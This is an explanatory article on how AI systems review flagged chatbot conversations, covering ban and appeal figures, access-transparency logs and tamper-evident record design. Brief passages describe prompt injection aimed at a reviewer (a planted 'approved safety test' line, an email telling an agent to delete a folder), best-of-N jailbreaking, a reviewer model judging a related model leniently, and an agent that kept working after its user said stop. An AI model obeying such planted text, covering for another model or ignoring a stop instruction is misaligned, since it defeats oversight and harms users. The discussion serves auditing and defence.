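# Accountability for AI systems that review flagged user conversations

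## How AI systems came to read flagged conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid certain uses, such as planning violence, writing malicious software or producing sexual material about children, and they search users' conversations for signs of such use. An automated filter, or occasionally a report from another user, *flags* a conversation as a possible breach of the rules. A reviewer then reads the conversation and decides whether it broke them. Until recently, that reviewer was usually a person. In its report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, OpenAI wrote that violations for which it might close an account were typically found through manual review by trained staff. Language models now do a growing share of this reading, and in some arrangements no employee of the AI company reads any of the conversations.

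An AI system that reviews flagged conversations is harder to hold to account than the chatbot itself. Users can see the chatbot's answers and complain about them, but they don't see the review, and they learn of it, if at all, from a warning or a closed account.

### Classifiers, reviewer models and reviewer agents

A *classifier* gives a text a score or a label, such as "likely weapons request", and other software or a person decides what to do about it. A language model used this way is also a classifier. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic described its classifiers as versions of its model Claude, with special prompts or extra training, each meant to detect a specific type of violation during the conversation. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) repeated that description.

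A *reviewer model* is a language model that reads a flagged conversation in context and recommends or makes a decision. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) say the main difference from older classifiers is that a language model can read the written policy. It can also reason about what the writer intended and explain its finding, whereas older classifiers learn patterns from thousands of labeled examples.

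A reviewer model that can also search, open other records or act is a *reviewer agent*. Palma, Kim and colleagues at Meta built one to find hijacked business advertising accounts, described in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026). It reviews ad accounts rather than chats, but the work is similar. The agent follows a checklist drawn from experts and uses tools to gather evidence (the age of a web domain, payment patterns, the history of a page) for up to 25 steps before it gives a verdict. An agent leaves more to record than a classifier, for which a score may be enough, because the agent may have opened a dozen records that nobody flagged.

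### One conversation, from flag to appeal

In an invented case, a man is writing a crime novel with a chatbot's help. One evening he asks how a character might build a bomb from shop-bought goods. The next evening he asks when the guards change at the courthouse, and names the real one in his town.

A classifier reads both messages, as it reads everyone's. To keep this affordable, a company can screen every message with a cheap classifier and send only some to an expensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described such a cascade at Anthropic, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small model screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to a larger one. The team ran a refined version on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, or one in 2,000.

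Even at rates that low, most flags can be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 out of ten million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 900 of them with a *false positive rate*, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, of 0.05 percent. It then also flags about 5,000 harmless conversations. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is 900 out of 5,900, or roughly 15 percent. Most of the conversations the next reader receives are therefore from people who have done nothing wrong, perhaps including the novelist.

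Software can act on flagged text before any employee has seen it. Anthropic's systems can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer and, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI says it may warn the user, block the answer or prevent the chat from being shared and, in very limited circumstances, ban the account. Flagging also affects how long data is kept. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

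Reports from people are the other source of flags, and they worked poorly in one test. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes how its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin in September 2025, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful answers to OpenAI. The company did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports.

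A reviewer model would then read both evenings together, so it could find the chapters and characters around the bomb question as well as the real courthouse. It might recommend dropping the matter, warning the user or calling in a person. Kath and colleagues note that large models are often too slow and expensive to check every message, so platforms tend to use them only for unclear cases. Reading the policy doesn't guarantee a better judgment, either. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that reasons directly from a written policy.

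A person may then read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained personnel assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time, with limited access and inside secure systems. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, says that staff "may review" flagged content. Under that looser wording, software could decide the novelist's case alone. Both documents list "reasoning models" among OpenAI's detection tools, but neither states which flags, if any, those models can dismiss. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described human reviewers who audited the automated systems and decided edge cases, which suggests that ordinary cases did not need a human reviewer.

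The human reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a closer look. *Escalation* means passing a case from an automated reviewer to a person, or from the company to an outside body. At OpenAI, the furthest step is referring a case to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

If the human reviewer takes the courthouse question at face value, the novelist faces enforcement. OpenAI can send a warning and leave the account open, impose a temporary safety suspension, or close the account permanently. After a ban, it may also close the user's other accounts. In 2024, OpenAI's system counted each account's violations and sent warnings automatically, and repeated misuse could lead to termination. For businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic issues warnings when violations across the customer's whole account reach certain thresholds, so one user with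 many violations could trigger a warning to a firm with many users.

The last stage is the appeal, and a banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the form. The user can also delete the account and export its data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic asks for patience with slow replies and does not state whether a person reads each appeal. OpenAI stated that a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations in 2024, but on its current pages it promises a review without specifying who or what carries it out. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs described losing an account after pasting in candidates' résumés, and then receiving a form letter that upheld the closure. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the story or tell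 whether anyone read the appeal.

### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). For July to December 2025, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals (Anthropic, 2026). It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, when it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025).

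Bans rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next. The number of appeals per hundred bans stayed at about 3.5, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3 to 10.6 percent. Anthropic does not explain either increase. Its ban total includes breaches of its terms and use from unsupported countries as well as dangerous conversations, and the company does not break it down by reason or by whether a person took part in the decision. The higher success rate could reflect more wrongful bans or more lenient review of appeals.

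Reversals on appeal are a poor measure of error. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4 percent of all bans, which would suggest a low error rate if everyone with a good case had appealed. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but no published data is available to narrow the range. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' internal channels, and 30 percent were reversed. That total includes decisions about single posts, so Anthropic's lower reversal rate does not show that its bans are more often correct.

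OpenAI is even harder to assess. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for bans or appeals. The separate figures it files for the EU count warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

### Why companies automate the reading

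The most obvious reason AI systems came to read flagged conversations is volume. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and even a tiny share of that is more than a staff can read carefully. Kath and colleagues describe human reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and the difficulty of applying complicated guidelines consistently. They see the language model mainly as an assistant that helps those reviewers by summarizing long evidence and drafting explanations.

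Another reason is that some misuse does not show up in any single conversation. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI gives the examples of people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic already summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. A reviewer needs the previous evening's chat to judge the novelist's courthouse question, and may need chats from other accounts to judge a coordinated attack. Looking for misuse spread across conversations therefore pushes companies toward using agents instead of reviewer models, and toward keeping text for longer.

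Longer storage alarmed business customers, many of whom had bought *zero data retention*, which means the AI company does not keep their prompts and responses after answering. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of these firms must follow strict rules about who may see legal files or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewers to be their own people. Anthropic therefore designed a system in which software analyzes the traffic and sends flags directly to the customer. OpenAI designed one in which its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, except in cases of suspected child abuse images.

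Privacy from employees benefits someone who has told a chatbot about an illness or a lawsuit, but it also removes a human check. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under the new design, the customer's staff do that work.

### Four ways a reviewer can fail

A reviewer can miss harm or accuse the innocent, and reducing one error tends to increase the other, as the Meta experiment shows. On 397 hard cases that specialists had also judged, the agent caught 92 percent of the hijacked accounts, but only 25 percent of the accounts it called hijacked really were, even though it had been instructed to presume that an account was not hijacked. Trained human reviewers caught 52 percent, and 51 percent of their accusations were correct. Palma and colleagues concluded that the agent was a good investigator but a bad judge,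 and left the final decision to a separate stage that used learned rules and probabilities. That stage cleared 97 of the agent's 138 false accusations but lost 13 real cases. On cases this difficult, neither the agent nor the human reviewers seem fit to close accounts unaided.

The choice of model can also affect whether a reviewer flags too much or too little. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labeled too little as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labeled too much. All four models are old now, but a company that replaces its reviewer model may still change which users it wrongs, even if its policy stays the same.

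An AI reviewer can also fail by revealing what it read. Its explanation for a flag may quote a novelist's unpublished chapters, or something he mentioned in passing about his marriage, and more people may see the explanation than would ever open the chat. Limiting the output to a category and a severity protects him, but it leaves staff with almost no way to judge whether the flag was right.

A user could also influence the reviewer by planting a line that tells it the chat is an approved safety test, because a language model receives its instructions and the conversation under review as the same kind of text. Some flagged conversations contain misconduct by an AI system, such as an agent that kept working after its user told it to stop. In those cases, the reviewer may be a copy or close relative of the model it is reviewing, and may judge it leniently.

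### What the records have to show

An *accountability trail* is the set of records that someone else can use to establish who or what read a conversation, under which rule, what the decision was and whether it was right. It has to start with what the reviewer read, whether that was the whole conversation, an extract or a summary, and, if the reviewer was an agent, every other record it opened. An access log like the one Anthropic keeps for its staff covers one part of this. If the text is gone, nobody can tell later whether the reviewer had the novelist's chapters when it judged the courthouse question.

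The record should also identify the versions of the model, its prompt and its tools, not just the product name, because each can change the outcome. Palma and colleagues also warn that agents may behave inconsistently from one run to the next. The record should include the rule as the reviewer received it. Companies have an interest in keeping these rules private that outsiders don't share. Palma and colleagues withheld the policy part of their agent's prompt as proprietary enforcement material, and a public usage policy is no substitute for the thresholds the reviewer applied.

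Reported results have to include the cases the reviewer dismissed. Appeals reveal some false accusations because banned users have a reason to complain, but no one appeals a dismissal. A reviewer that dismisses real threats can therefore look faultless in every published figure until someone carries one out.

The user can check the record or contest the decision if the notice gives enough detail to answer. There are fewer options outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body, certified under the Digital Services Act, to which people in the EU can take a dispute over a suspended account. The body covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots.

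## Records of who opened a conversation at Anthropic and Microsoft

Some of Anthropic's business customers can find out when an Anthropic employee has read their text. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a downloadable feed with an entry for each time an employee viewed a prompt or an answer. Anthropic's automated systems also read this text, usually before any employee does and increasingly in place of one, but the feed has no entries for their reading.

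Microsoft's main control comes earlier, before an employee opens flagged text. A language model reads the text by default, and an employee needs a manager's approval to open any of it. Microsoft's abuse monitoring documentation mentions no comparable feed for customers.

### One entry, field by field

In the sample entry in Anthropic's documentation, someone in a department called Safeguards opened a message on June 8, 2026, at 17:12:06, and Anthropic's software recorded the event about three seconds later. The entry leaves out the message's text but includes its identifier, a string that Anthropic also sent to the customer with the original answer. If the customer saved the identifier along with the user and the name of the application, it can look up exactly which request the employee read. Otherwise, it learns only that somebody read something. The field for the conversation to which a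 message belongs is empty for now, so the customer has to work out for itself which entries came from the same conversation.

Each entry identifies the employee only by department, and the email address field is always blank. Anthropic gives no reason for this, though people who read threats and abuse for a living have an obvious interest in keeping their names private. As a result, a customer with forty entries can't tell whether one employee or forty opened the messages. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a similar log, in which an entry can include the employee's location and a support case number. A case number is probably more useful to a customer than a general reason, because the customer can quote it when asking what happened.

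Anthropic gives its reasons as codes. The June 2026 version of its *Access Transparency* had two: "safety_review", for investigating safety concerns or breaches of the usage policy, and "incident_response", for incidents affecting the customer. The current version adds two for text that Anthropic keeps longer than usual, either to investigate a policy violation or as evidence for a report of child sexual abuse. Anthropic calls the list closed and promises to update the page if it adds a code. The codes are broad. "safety_review" would cover both the novelist's question about a bomb and a suspected campaign of state espionage, and the entry doesn't include the rule the employee applied.

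Other fields identify the customer's organization and the workspace, a subdivision of its account. A newer field can identify one of the customer's own customers. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic introduced "user profiles" on October 20, 2026, so that a business reselling Claude can indicate whose request it is passing on. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that one person instead of the whole business. But Anthropic does not offer Access Transparency to platforms that serve Claude to their own users, which seem to be the businesses that would find the field most useful.

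An entry can take up to two business days to appear, so a customer may not learn until Tuesday that someone opened a message on Friday evening. Anthropic advises against using the feed as an alarm. Software that collects entries by creation time has to look back at least two business days on each run, or it may miss late ones. A customer that turns off the interface cannot see new entries, but Anthropic keeps recording them and delivers them when the customer turns it back on.

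### Products and readers outside the feed

Access Transparency covers text that customers send through Anthropic's API, including from the coding tool Claude Code, and through the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. It doesn't cover the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, the Claude apps that companies buy for their staff, the test page in the developer console, uploaded files, or requests submitted in bulk. It also doesn't cover Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or the Google-managed service on Google Cloud, through which other companies sell access to Claude.

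Eligible businesses have to request the feed, and Anthropic does not guarantee entries for text written before it switched the feed on. The novelist would probably use an ordinary subscription, which gives him no way to find out whether an employee opened his chapters.

In June, Anthropic stated its rule on machine reading under the heading "Automated processing is not logged". An empty feed meant that no person at Anthropic had viewed the text, but automated systems might have processed all of it. The current version keeps that rule, except for text that software selects for preservation.

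Under this rule, the number of entries can fall even though every flagged conversation is still read. Suppose a company's traffic produces 1,000 flags a month and employees read all of them. The feed then has at least 1,000 entries. If a reviewer model takes over and passes only ten cases to a person, the count drops to about ten. A customer who looks only at the feed could take this for a gain in privacy. It may be one, since many people would rather have software than a stranger read their medical questions, but the customer no longer has a record of the other 990 decisions.

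Anthropic writes that the internal tools that can access covered text create a log entry each time a person views it. An engineer who accessed the stored data some other way might leave no record, and the customer would have to trust Anthropic that there is no other way to access it.

### The 30-day rule and text kept for longer

Access Transparency became more important on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to the 5.2 versions added on November 9. The change affected businesses with zero data retention but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

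Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing misuse that no single request reveals. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that checks only one variation may not flag it.

The 30-day storage rule applies wherever Anthropic or a partner offers these models, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, where Access Transparency does not operate. A business there can have 30 days of its text stored without receiving any Access Transparency entries from Anthropic, and has to rely on whatever logs the cloud provider offers. Anthropic lets some businesses temporarily keep zero data retention for the Fable models until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the stored text in the customer's own cloud.

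Anthropic has given differing accounts of what happens after the 30 days. In the June version of its Access Transparency documentation, Anthropic wrote that text was preserved, meaning stored beyond the normal period, only after a person had viewed it, "because preservation is initiated from a human review". In its article on retention, Anthropic exempts text from deletion if its automated safety systems have flagged the text or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. On the page listing the covered models, Anthropic exempts text "subject to a safety investigation".

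These statements conflict if a flag alone is enough to stop the deletion. Anthropic could then hold a customer's text for longer than 30 days while the customer's feed was empty, which the June documentation appeared to rule out. Perhaps the article on retention omits a step, and an employee always read the flagged text before Anthropic kept it. Or perhaps flagged text stayed where it was, and "preservation" referred only to moving it into separate storage. That fits poorly with Anthropic's definition of preservation, which covers any specific content it keeps past the standard period.

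The current documentation resolves part of the conflict. Anthropic now writes that preservation "ordinarily" follows human review, but that an automated safety system can also start it, and that the customer receives an entry in both cases. Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed the system or corrected the description, or whether every flag leads to longer storage.

The entry also has no field for whether a person or a machine made the decision. The sample lists the department as Safeguards, as it would for a human view. A customer can make a good guess by searching the feed for an earlier human view of the same message. If none has appeared after two business days, software probably made the decision. It seems odd to make customers infer this when one more field could record it.

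The question matters most for customers with a *customer-managed key*, an encryption key that they control and can withdraw. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* states that the company loses the ability to decrypt the protected data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. Preserved text is an exception because Anthropic re-encrypts it without the customer's key so that an investigation can continue. An automated system can therefore permanently take a message out of the customer's control, and the entry in the feed is the customer's evidence that this happened.

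Such a customer has a second source of information because the cloud provider that holds the key logs each use of it, and Anthropic can't edit that log. But Anthropic's systems keep a key in memory for short periods, so an employee may open several messages without adding a line to the provider's log. The customer can therefore use each record only as a rough check on the other.

### When a person reads flagged text at Microsoft

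Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and does its own monitoring of how customers use them. As late as July 2024, people reviewed the flagged text. *Abuse Monitoring human review location* (Egle, 2024), a question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes the company's description of the process, in which authorized employees assessed flagged text and confirmed or corrected the classifier's finding. The change log of Microsoft's data-privacy documentation records the addition of AI review on November 18, 2024. According to the documentation, language models now do the review by default, with human reviewers "as necessary".

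The process starts with classifiers that label harmful text by category and severity. Other software then looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as frequent harmful requests or repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and scores them. Microsoft may then select a sample of the flagged text for a second reading. A language model normally does this reading, to confirm or reject the first analysis.

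The July 2025 version of Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring was more specific about when a person steps in. An employee might read the text if the automated review did not reach a required level of confidence in a complex case, or if the automated system was unavailable. This is a sensible way to save labor, but it depends heavily on the model's confidence being accurate. If the model is confident but wrong, no employee reviews the case, whether the model has dismissed a real threat or mistaken a novelist's fiction for abuse. Microsoft does not publish the required confidence levels or the share of cases that reach an employee. It also does not promise that a person will read the text before the company suspends a customer.

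An employee who needs to read a customer's text must request access each time, and a team manager must approve the request. The employee then uses a specially secured computer and retrieves items by their request numbers, which makes it hard to browse a customer's conversations. Employees can read only text that the system has already flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For customers whose service runs in the European Economic Area, the employees are also located there.

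Manager approval at Microsoft can stop an unjustified reading before it happens, whereas an entry in Anthropic's feed arrives after the employee has read the message. But the manager and the employee both work for Microsoft, and the customer sees neither the request nor the approval. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed enough abuse, and usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem. If an employee reads a confidential document and finds nothing wrong, the process Microsoft describes includes no message to the customer. Anthropic's feed would show that reading to a covered customer.

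Microsoft stores less from automated review than from human review. It stores prompts and answers for human reviewers, for up to 30 days according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a forum answer by a Microsoft employee. The current data-privacy page gives no period. When a language model does the review, Microsoft stores no prompts or answers. This protects the customer's privacy, but nobody can later check the model's conclusion against the text unless the customer kept a copy. Microsoft does not state whether it keeps the conclusion or records which version of the model reached it.

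Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it. They must be businesses that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible program, and Microsoft may apply stricter conditions to some advanced models. Automated review can continue after a customer opts out. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without people, and it may ask a customer whose traffic looks abusive to accept human review again to reduce the risk of losing access. Customers can check the "ContentLogging" setting, which is "false" when storage is off. Microsoft reports this value itself, so checking it can help a customer find a setup mistake but would not expose a false statement by Microsoft.

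### How a log can reveal a change

Any access log that a company keeps about itself has the same weakness, since the company could edit it. Anthropic writes that it records every employee's access to the stored text in a "tamper-proof log" that the reviewers can't suppress or change. This protects against a dishonest reviewer more than against the company, which runs the log. For customers of Access Transparency, Anthropic is now testing a stronger *tamper-evident log*, which lets the customer detect later changes and deletions without relying on Anthropic's systems.

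Such logs depend on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

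h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash for entry number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose entries 1, 2 and 3 record views on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the customer saves h(3). If the company later deletes Tuesday's view or changes its reason code, recalculating h(2) gives a different value. h(3) depends on h(2), so it also changes and no longer matches the customer's copy, which the company can't alter. Without that outside copy, the company could recalculate the whole chain and hide the change.

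Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an old entry is in the chain, the customer needs every later entry, which is awkward if some concern other people, and has to recalculate all the hashes up to the latest. In a log with 1,048,576 entries, checking the oldest takes more than a million steps.

A Merkle tree solves both problems by arranging the hashes in pairs. The entries' hashes form the bottom row, the leaves. Each pair of leaves has a parent, each pair of parents has its own parent, and so on up to a single hash at the top, the root. In a draft standard for such logs, the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, defines the value of each parent as the hash of its two children's combined values. Any change to an entry therefore changes its leaf and every hash on the path up to and including the root.

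With eight entries, a customer who wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log needs only three other hashes:

1. The customer hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the parent of entries 3 and 4.
2. The customer combines this with the parent of entries 1 and 2, which gives a hash for the first four entries.
3. The customer combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the root.

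An inclusion proof shows that a log contains a particular entry without revealing the text of any other entry. Each level added to the log's hash tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A consistency proof confirms that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The saved root should be the hash of the left half of the new tree. Anthropic supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, the customer combines it with the saved root, and the result should equal the new root. If Anthropic had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the two would not match. Anthropic also signs its log, so a customer with two signed roots that can't both come from the same unaltered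 log has evidence that a court or an auditor can check.

These guarantees apply only to data in the tree. Anthropic leaves the workspace identifier out of the leaf, for example, so an inclusion proof doesn't cover that field. Entries from before Anthropic created a customer's log have no leaf. A company could also show one version of a log to the customer and another to an auditor, and each version would pass its checks. The customer and the auditor would have to compare roots to notice the difference.

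The larger gap concerns events that nobody recorded. Suppose that employees open five messages and the software writes four entries. The tree then has four consecutively numbered leaves, and every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds even though one message has no entry. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks on whether the operator runs a log correctly from the check on whether its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have finished. For an access log, the customer also has to ask whether any entries are missing, which no proof can show.

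A company could narrow the gap by requiring a log entry before an employee can open a conversation. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes systems in which a user's software verifies an inclusion proof before it accepts an item from a log. The storage system could similarly keep a conversation encrypted until it received proof of the entry. An employee using the normal tools could then not read a conversation without leaving a record. An outside auditor could also have employees open test conversations by different routes and check whether all the entries arrived. Neither measure helps if there is an unknown second copy of the text.

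### A specimen record for one machine review

The technique works equally well for machine reviews, but neither Anthropic's nor Microsoft's documentation includes a format for recording one. The invented example record below follows the novelist's case, with a reviewer agent that reads both evenings of his chat and then searches his older conversations.

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and times | No. 48,213. Opened October 14, 2026, 21:07:33; decided 21:07:52 |
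| Content identifier | Messages A17 to A64, complete text of both evenings; hash 9f3c… |
| Reason for opening | Flag from weapons classifier, version 12; score 0.83, threshold 0.80 |
| Model version | Reviewer model, version 4.1; hash of its instructions 77ab… |
| Policy version | Internal rules on violent threats, version 7.2, sections 3 and 4 |
| Tools used | Search of account history, one query; web search, one query |
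| Other records opened | Conversation B, messages B02 to B31, not flagged; hash c05e… |
| Decision | Recommends a warning: user named a real courthouse |
| Confidence | 0.71; cases below 0.90 go to a person |
| Escalation | Sent to human review queue at 21:07:53 |
| Later human verdict | Entry no. 48,377, October 16: reviewer R-19 read the full text and found no violation |

The human verdict is a separate entry because changing an old entry would change its hash. It links back to the machine's review, although the table shows the two together. It would be sensible to split the machine's review as well, with one entry before the agent receives the text and another when it decides. If the agent crashed, or someone removed an embarrassing result before it was logged, the first entry would still be there without a matching decision.

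The reviewer's number, R-19, is a compromise between publishing a name and giving only a department. An auditor could use it to see that one person had approved 400 warnings in an afternoon.

The specimen lists conversation B because the agent opened it, although nothing in it had triggered a flag. The web search matters because a query can carry the user's words to another company. To help detect prompt injection, in which planted text changes what a language model does, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend logging the output of the model's tools and the identifiers, sources and hashes of the documents it retrieves. In one of their examples, an agent searches a mailbox and finds an email telling it to delete a project folder. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a chat containing a false notice of an "approved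 safety test".

Zhang and colleagues also advise recording where outside text appears in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end. The specimen would need to include that position for an auditor to repeat the review under the same conditions.

Recording the model's confidence in every case, including those it dismisses, lets someone test whether that confidence is reliable. Suppose the log contains 10,000 dismissals with a confidence above 0.90. People reread 500 of them, chosen at random, and disagree with 15. The error rate is about 3 percent, which suggests roughly 300 mistaken dismissals among the 10,000. Without a record of the dismissals, no one could draw this sample, and outsiders could not evaluate Microsoft's rule of calling in a person when confidence is low.

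### Size and privacy

The size of such records, which is one objection to keeping them, depends on what they contain. Suppose a company handles a billion exchanges a day and flags one in 2,000, the rate that Anthropic's refined classifier reached in its trial. If each flag led to one review and each record took up two kilobytes, the log would grow by one gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk.

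Storing the text each time would take much more space. If an agent read one flagged conversation and ten others for each review, at 100 kilobytes per conversation, a day's reviews would add 550 gigabytes. A full record of every classifier pass would add two terabytes a day, even without any text. Recording each classifier's version, its number of flags and a random sample of its scores would probably be enough.

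The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. Microsoft observes in *Announcing protected Gen AI content in Azure Monitor Application Insights* (November 2026) that users put personal and health information into prompts, by accident or on purpose, and that the logs of AI applications can pick it up. A log that copied flagged conversations would gather the most sensitive material in one place and give more people a reason to look at it. Deleting a user's text from the log would also be difficult, because tamper-evident logs are designed so that deletions break the hashes.

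The usual answer is to keep hashes and pointers in the log, as the specimen does, and the text in separate storage with its own rules for access and deletion. The company can then delete the text after 30 days and the log will still pass its checks. A plain hash is not quite safe for short messages, though, because someone who suspects that a user wrote a particular sentence can hash that sentence and compare the result. To prevent this, the company can add a secret random number to each text before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text.

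Once the text is deleted, the log can still prove that version 4.1 of the model read messages A17 to A64 and recommended a warning, but nobody can judge whether the recommendation was right. Zhang and colleagues want logs to include raw prompts and retrieved passages, because an investigator looking for planted instructions has to see the words. Hashes don't remove this conflict between privacy and checking, but they do let a company store text for different periods in different cases. The company could keep the text that led to a ban until the appeal deadline has passed, and have people reread a sample of dismissals before the ordinary deletion date. A user who has saved a copy of the chat could also prove that it was the text the reviewer read, if the company had given them the secret number.

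A record can harm someone even if it doesn't include the text of their message. When Anthropic preserves a message as evidence for a child-abuse report, the customer's feed receives the code "csae_report" and the message's identifier. If the customer followed Anthropic's advice and saved identifiers alongside the details of each request, an administrator can look up which employee wrote the message. An automated system can start a preservation, so the administrator could identify the employee before anyone has checked whether the flag was correct.

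## Review in storage the customer controls at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule kept some businesses from using its best models. Firms with zero data retention had to turn on storage to use Claude Fable 5, and many chose not to use it, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of the model because that would have exposed its private test questions.

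In an August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across conversations without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves stored conversations from Anthropic's servers to the customer's cloud account.

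Part of the customers' objection was practical. A bank that lets another company hold its clients' data has to notify those clients, change contracts and meet its own rules on storage and audits. Anthropic says it worked on the new design with more than 100 customers, including a group made up of the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the consulting firm Convective. Anthropic opened a public beta of its system in November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, both directly and through Amazon's cloud, as well as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is to follow (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Neither system covers consumer subscriptions, so neither applies to the novelist with the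 courthouse question.

### Three sessions at an insurance company

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a pattern that appears only across conversations. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Suppose three questions come from a programmer's account at an insurance company, each in a separate session. Monday's is about flaws in a file-transfer program, Wednesday's is about how to keep remote access to a server after it restarts, and Friday's is about which actions security software tends to notice. The questions could come from a thief using a stolen password, a tester the insurer hired to attack its own network, or an AI agent that has strayed from its task. A classifier that judges each session separately might pass all three sessions.

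Anthropic's system sends the prompts and answers to the insurer's cloud storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this material "Sealed Safety Data". Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If it connects the three sessions, it creates a Safety Case. The insurer's security staff can fetch the case from their storage or receive it in the software they already use for other security alarms. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the staff have to find the conversations themselves and ask the programmer about them.

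OpenAI's system seems to store less. According to Convective's description of OpenAI's developer guide, the system saves an exchange only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system then encrypts the exchange and writes it to the insurer's storage with an expiry date 30 days later, and the insurer must not delete it before then. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy of the record.

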